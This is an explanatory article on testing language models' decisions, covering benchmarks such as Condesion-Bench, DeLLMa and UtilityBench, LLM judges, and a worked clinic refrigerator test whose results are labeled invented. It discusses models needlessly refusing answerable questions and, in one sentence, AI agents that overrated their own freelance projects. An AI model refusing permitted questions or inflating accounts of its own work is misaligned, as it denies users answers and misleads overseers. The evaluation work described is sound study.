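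In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested one input to a decision, the list of objectives. They asked GPT-4o mini to list objectives for six organizational and policy decisions for which decision analysts had already published careful lists, then scored the model's lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median scores were 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but only 2.75 for being complete and 2 for being concise. For the evacuation of large buildings, the model listed 20 objectives but left out the risk to rescuers.

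Many of the objectives mattered only as a means to another one. For self-driving cars, the model listed a short response time, which matters because it makes the car safer. Someone who weighted both response time and safety would count safety twice, and the weighted total could favor the wrong car. A longer prompt explaining all nine properties raised only 15 of 54 scores and lowered six.

Ralph Keeney, who had published the evacuation objectives, said the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create" but not fit for a serious decision analysis. A model can fall well short of an expert and still help most people. Simon and Siebert did the scoring themselves, although an author of each original paper reviewed the scores. GPT-4o mini is also old and small.

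### Four standards of correctness

A tester who wants to grade the choice itself needs something to compare it with.

| Standard | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A computed best action | Whether the choice fits the stated facts and values | Whether those were the right facts and values |
| Results over many cases | Whether the advice tends to work | Whether a particular decision was sound |
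| A panel of experts | Whether informed people would defend the choice | Whether the experts are right, and whether they share the user's values |
| Consistency across matched prompts | That something is wrong, if equivalent questions get different answers | Whether a consistent choice is a good one |

Judging decisions by their results requires many cases. If a physician correctly recommends the bypass operation to ten similar patients, each with a 92% chance of surviving it, there is a 57% chance that at least one will die (1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>). Even with thousands of patients, nobody sees how those who had surgery would have fared without it. Stock prices, by contrast, show what every option would have paid, which is one reason they are convenient for benchmarks.

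No standard can settle a disagreement about values. More data may bring a panel together if its members disagree about the odds. But if some care more about safety and others about speed, a majority vote only shows which view is more common on that panel. A tester can still mark a model down for choosing an option that is worse than another in every respect, or for ignoring the user's stated priorities.

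### The best stocks in hindsight

*Condesion-Bench* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's choice with a computed best action. On each of 251 trading days, a model received recent prices, accounts and news for 15 large US companies. It had to decide how many shares of each to buy at the opening price, to make the most profit by the close. It also had to meet three conditions, such as avoiding health care companies, buying only stocks whose price had risen recently, and staying within a budget.

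GPT-5-mini met all the conditions on 91% of days and GPT-5 on 89%, compared with 51% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Budgets account for much of the gap. GPT-5 never broke the budget condition, while GPT-4.1 broke it about 30% of the time.

To score profit, the researchers used the closing prices to find the most and least profitable purchases that met the conditions. A model's score is

(its profit − the worst profit) / (the best profit − the worst profit).

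Eight newer models, tested on about half the days, averaged between 0.38 and 0.53 when they met the conditions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to find good actions even when they follow the conditions.

The profit scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the best purchase would gain $300 and the worst would lose $300, a model that breaks even scores 0.5. Hardly anyone can predict a single day's price movements, and the scores are about what one would expect from someone who can't. The models did better when they proposed several purchases and the researchers kept the most profitable valid one, but choosing the best of several random purchases would also raise the score. Whether a model met the conditions is a fairer test, because it had all the information it needed to meet them.

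### One harvest and 120 questions

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, built a method that makes a model calculate expected utility explicitly. It first appeared in 2024. In one task, a California farmer wants to know which fruit will bring in the most revenue next year. The method has four steps:

1. The model lists unknowns that could affect revenue, such as drought, and a few possible values for each.
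2. It rates how likely each value is, in words such as "somewhat likely", and a program converts the words to probabilities.
3. The program draws scenarios from those probabilities. The model ranks combinations of a scenario and a fruit, such as avocados in a drought, and a formula turns the rankings into utilities.
4. The program averages the utilities for each fruit and picks the highest.

With this method, GPT-4 picked the fruit that turned out best in 73.3% of the farming questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so in 33.3% when asked directly. On similar questions about stocks, GPT-4 was right 64.2% of the time and o1-preview 35.0%. Random guessing would be right about 30% of the time.

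These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 120 farming questions are all the possible groups of two or more from the same seven fruits, and the researchers graded them all on one year's prices and yields. The top fruit appears in 63 of the groups, so a method that identified only that fruit and picked it whenever possible would score at least 52.5%. The stock questions likewise used seven investments and one month, December 2023.

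The forecasts also seem to have contributed little. In a version with fewer scenarios, replacing GPT-4's probabilities with equal ones reduced accuracy from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two questions. Much of the benefit may have come from making the model compare the fruits under many conditions.

The method also lets the farmer see that the model gave drought a high probability, disagree, and change it, which is useful regardless of those results. Later methods keep this feature. *DecisionFlow* (2025) has a model infer a utility function and score each option within stated constraints. *LAMDA* has a model draw an influence diagram, a chart of how the choices, uncertainties and values in a problem affect each other, and reports better decisions than models made alone.

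### Putting a price on mistakes

*UtilityBench* scores each wrong answer by the harm it could do. Half of its 15,000 questions have a known answer. The other half either lack the information needed to answer them or rest on a false premise, so the model should decline to answer or point out the problem.

To set the prices, the researchers showed language models four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would do the most harm and which the least. They combined the choices into a cost *L* for each question, with a median of 2 and a maximum of about 105. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L*, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2. By the threshold rule, a model that knows a question has an answer should give one only if its chance of being right is at least

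(*L* − 2) / (*L* + 1).

That is 50% when the penalty for a mistake is 5, and about 97% for the question with the largest penalty. When the penalty is 2 or less, the model should always guess.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62%. On the overall scale, from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), Gemini led all 20 models with 0.82, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73.

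The researchers ran that comparison with reasoning turned off. Turning it on in four models raised their accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points, but they declined fewer of the questions they should have declined. Their overall scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.03. Prompting the models to consider each question's risks before answering helped two of the four considerably and the other two hardly at all.

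The benchmark's rankings depend on choices that its users may want to change. It has as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones, which is true of few real services, so the mix favors cautious models. The ranking also starts to shift noticeably if the penalty for a needless refusal is 8 points instead of 2. The penalties assume that an ordinary adult acts on the wrong answer, whereas a pharmacist might notice a wrong dose. As a check, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking of mistakes by severity had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The students and models broadly agreed about which mistakes were worse, but not closely enough to settle the penalty for a particular mistake.

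### When the question leaves out a value

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) describes a question about which of two students should win a scholarship. One has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and the other has 8.7 and severe need. The question gives no weights for grades and need, so the facts don't determine who should win. Venugopal calls such questions underdetermined and conjectures that a model's answer can't follow from the stated facts, avoid favoring either student without justification, and name a winner all at once.

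This claim is nearly true by definition, since naming a winner requires a criterion and the question doesn't include one. The practical advice is more useful. A model can ask for the missing criterion, give a conditional answer, or recommend an option and state its assumptions. Venugopal supports the argument with examples rather than an experiment.

A model that asked about every unstated goal would be exhausting to use. If someone asks which of two umbrellas to buy, it doesn't help to ask whether they want to stay dry. A fair test therefore needs some questions where the model should ask and others where it should answer directly. For example, if one student has both better grades and greater need, the model should name that student without asking which criterion matters more.

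Conditional answers also vary in quality. "Choose the second student if need counts for more than a third of the decision" would give the committee a specific question to settle, whereas "It depends on your priorities" is true of almost any choice. A tester can check whether a conditional answer names the missing value, correctly says which option a higher value would favor, and gives roughly the right tipping point.

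### Models as judges

Having people grade thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. The judge's verdict may change because of the wording of its instructions, the order of the answers, or chance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using more than a million judgments from six models.

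People often try to make a judge more reliable by lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0 for a Qwen model reduced the chance that two identical requests would get different verdicts from 35% to under 1%, but the effect of wording on the verdicts rose almost fivefold. Someone who only repeated the same request would think the judge had become reliable, even though another phrasing might consistently produce the opposite verdict.

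In one comparison, the order of the answers had the largest estimated effect for two other judges, Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers usually correct for this by asking in both orders and combining the verdicts. A judge that always picks the first answer will then produce a tie, so the tester has to decide in advance how to count ties. In the Qwen experiment, changing only the rule for counting ties moved the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by almost 10 percentage points.

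A model may also favor its own work, like the agents that overrated their freelance projects. *UtilityBench* combined judges from several developers because each model has its own preferences. Combining judges helps less when the models share a preference, such as one for confident prose. It is safer not to use a judge for anything a program can check, such as which option the model chose.

### A complete test

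Suppose the clinic has to rent a refrigerator for its vaccines for one year. Insurance covers spoiled vaccines, but a breakdown means canceling appointments.

| | Refrigerator A | Refrigerator B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the year | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of a breakdown | 20% | 5% |
| Appointments canceled in a breakdown | 100 | 100 |

On average, A leads to 20 cancellations and B to 5. If avoiding a cancellation is worth *v* dollars to the clinic, A's expected cost is 2,000 + 20*v* and B's is 3,000 + 5*v*. These costs are equal when *v* is about $67. A is better when *v* is $30 ($2,600 against $3,150), and B is better when *v* is $120 ($3,600 against $4,400).

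The manager writes five versions of the case, each saying that the clinic wants the lowest expected cost:

- **Low value:** a cancellation costs the clinic $30. The best choice is A.
- **High value:** a cancellation costs $120. The best choice is B.
- **Relevant change:** a cancellation costs $30, but a breakdown would cancel 300 appointments. The best choice is now B, at $3,450 against $3,800.
- **Irrelevant change:** the same as the low-value version, plus the fact that the clinic spent $4,000 last year repairing a refrigerator it has since scrapped. The best choice is still A.
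- **Missing value:** the case doesn't say what a cancellation costs. The best response is to ask, or to recommend B if a cancellation costs more than about $67 and A otherwise.

A strong model would find this easy if the numbers were in a table, so the manager scatters them through a page of realistic emails. Evaluators have to write down the best responses before the first run, or they will be tempted to accept a persuasive wrong answer.

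Each model gets each version 20 times, each time in a new conversation. Half of the runs list B first, and half use a second wording. The model ends with its choice on a separate line, and a program scores only that line. For the missing-value version, the manager removes everything from the answer except the condition or question, which a colleague then checks. Other colleagues rate the prose from 1 to 10 without knowing which choices were right.

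The manager also needs something to compare the models with, such as a simple rule ("always rent the more reliable one") and the answers of 100 colleagues. Each colleague sees only one version, with 20 people per version, because people who saw several might repeat their earlier answers. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly studies models alongside standard ordering formulas and people.

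The results below are invented. They show the percentage of best responses.

| Version | Best response | Model X | Model Y | Simple rule | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | A | 95 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| High value | B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Relevant change | B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Irrelevant change | A | 90 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| Missing value | Ask or give the condition | 55 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
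| Average rating of the prose | | 6.8 | 8.9 | | |

Model Y wrote the best answers, so the manager would have picked it if he or she had judged the models by reading them. Y was perfect on two versions, but B was right in both. It also chose B in 60% of the low-value runs, where A was right. Over the four versions with complete information, it averaged 64%, compared with 50% for the simple rule and 70% for people. It seems mostly to choose the more reliable option, whatever a cancellation costs.

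The old repair bill may have pushed Y further toward B, since Y's score fell from 40% (8 of 20 runs) to 15% (3 of 20). But a gap that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the bill had no effect, so the manager would need more runs to be sure.

Model X averaged 94% on the same four versions, well above the people, and its choice changed when it should have. But when the cost of a cancellation was missing, 9 of 20 responses contained neither a question about it nor the right condition. The manager can still use X, but should include that cost in the prompt or instruct X to ask for it.

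X's 20 runs should not be treated as the opinions of 20 people. NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* reports that models often match people's accuracy but not their natural variability. A model that misreads an email once may misread it the same way every time, so running it again may not reveal a mistake that a colleague might catch.

More runs would give a better estimate of how X handles refrigerators but reveal little about how it handles staffing or leases. For that, the manager needs more cases, perhaps 20 or 30 from the clinic's own past decisions, with the best choices worked out from what was known at the time. The cases are best kept private so that they don't end up in a future model's training data. The manager should also include a spreadsheet in the comparison. It would have scored 100% on the four complete versions, so X is only worth using there if finding the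 numbers in the emails is the hard part.
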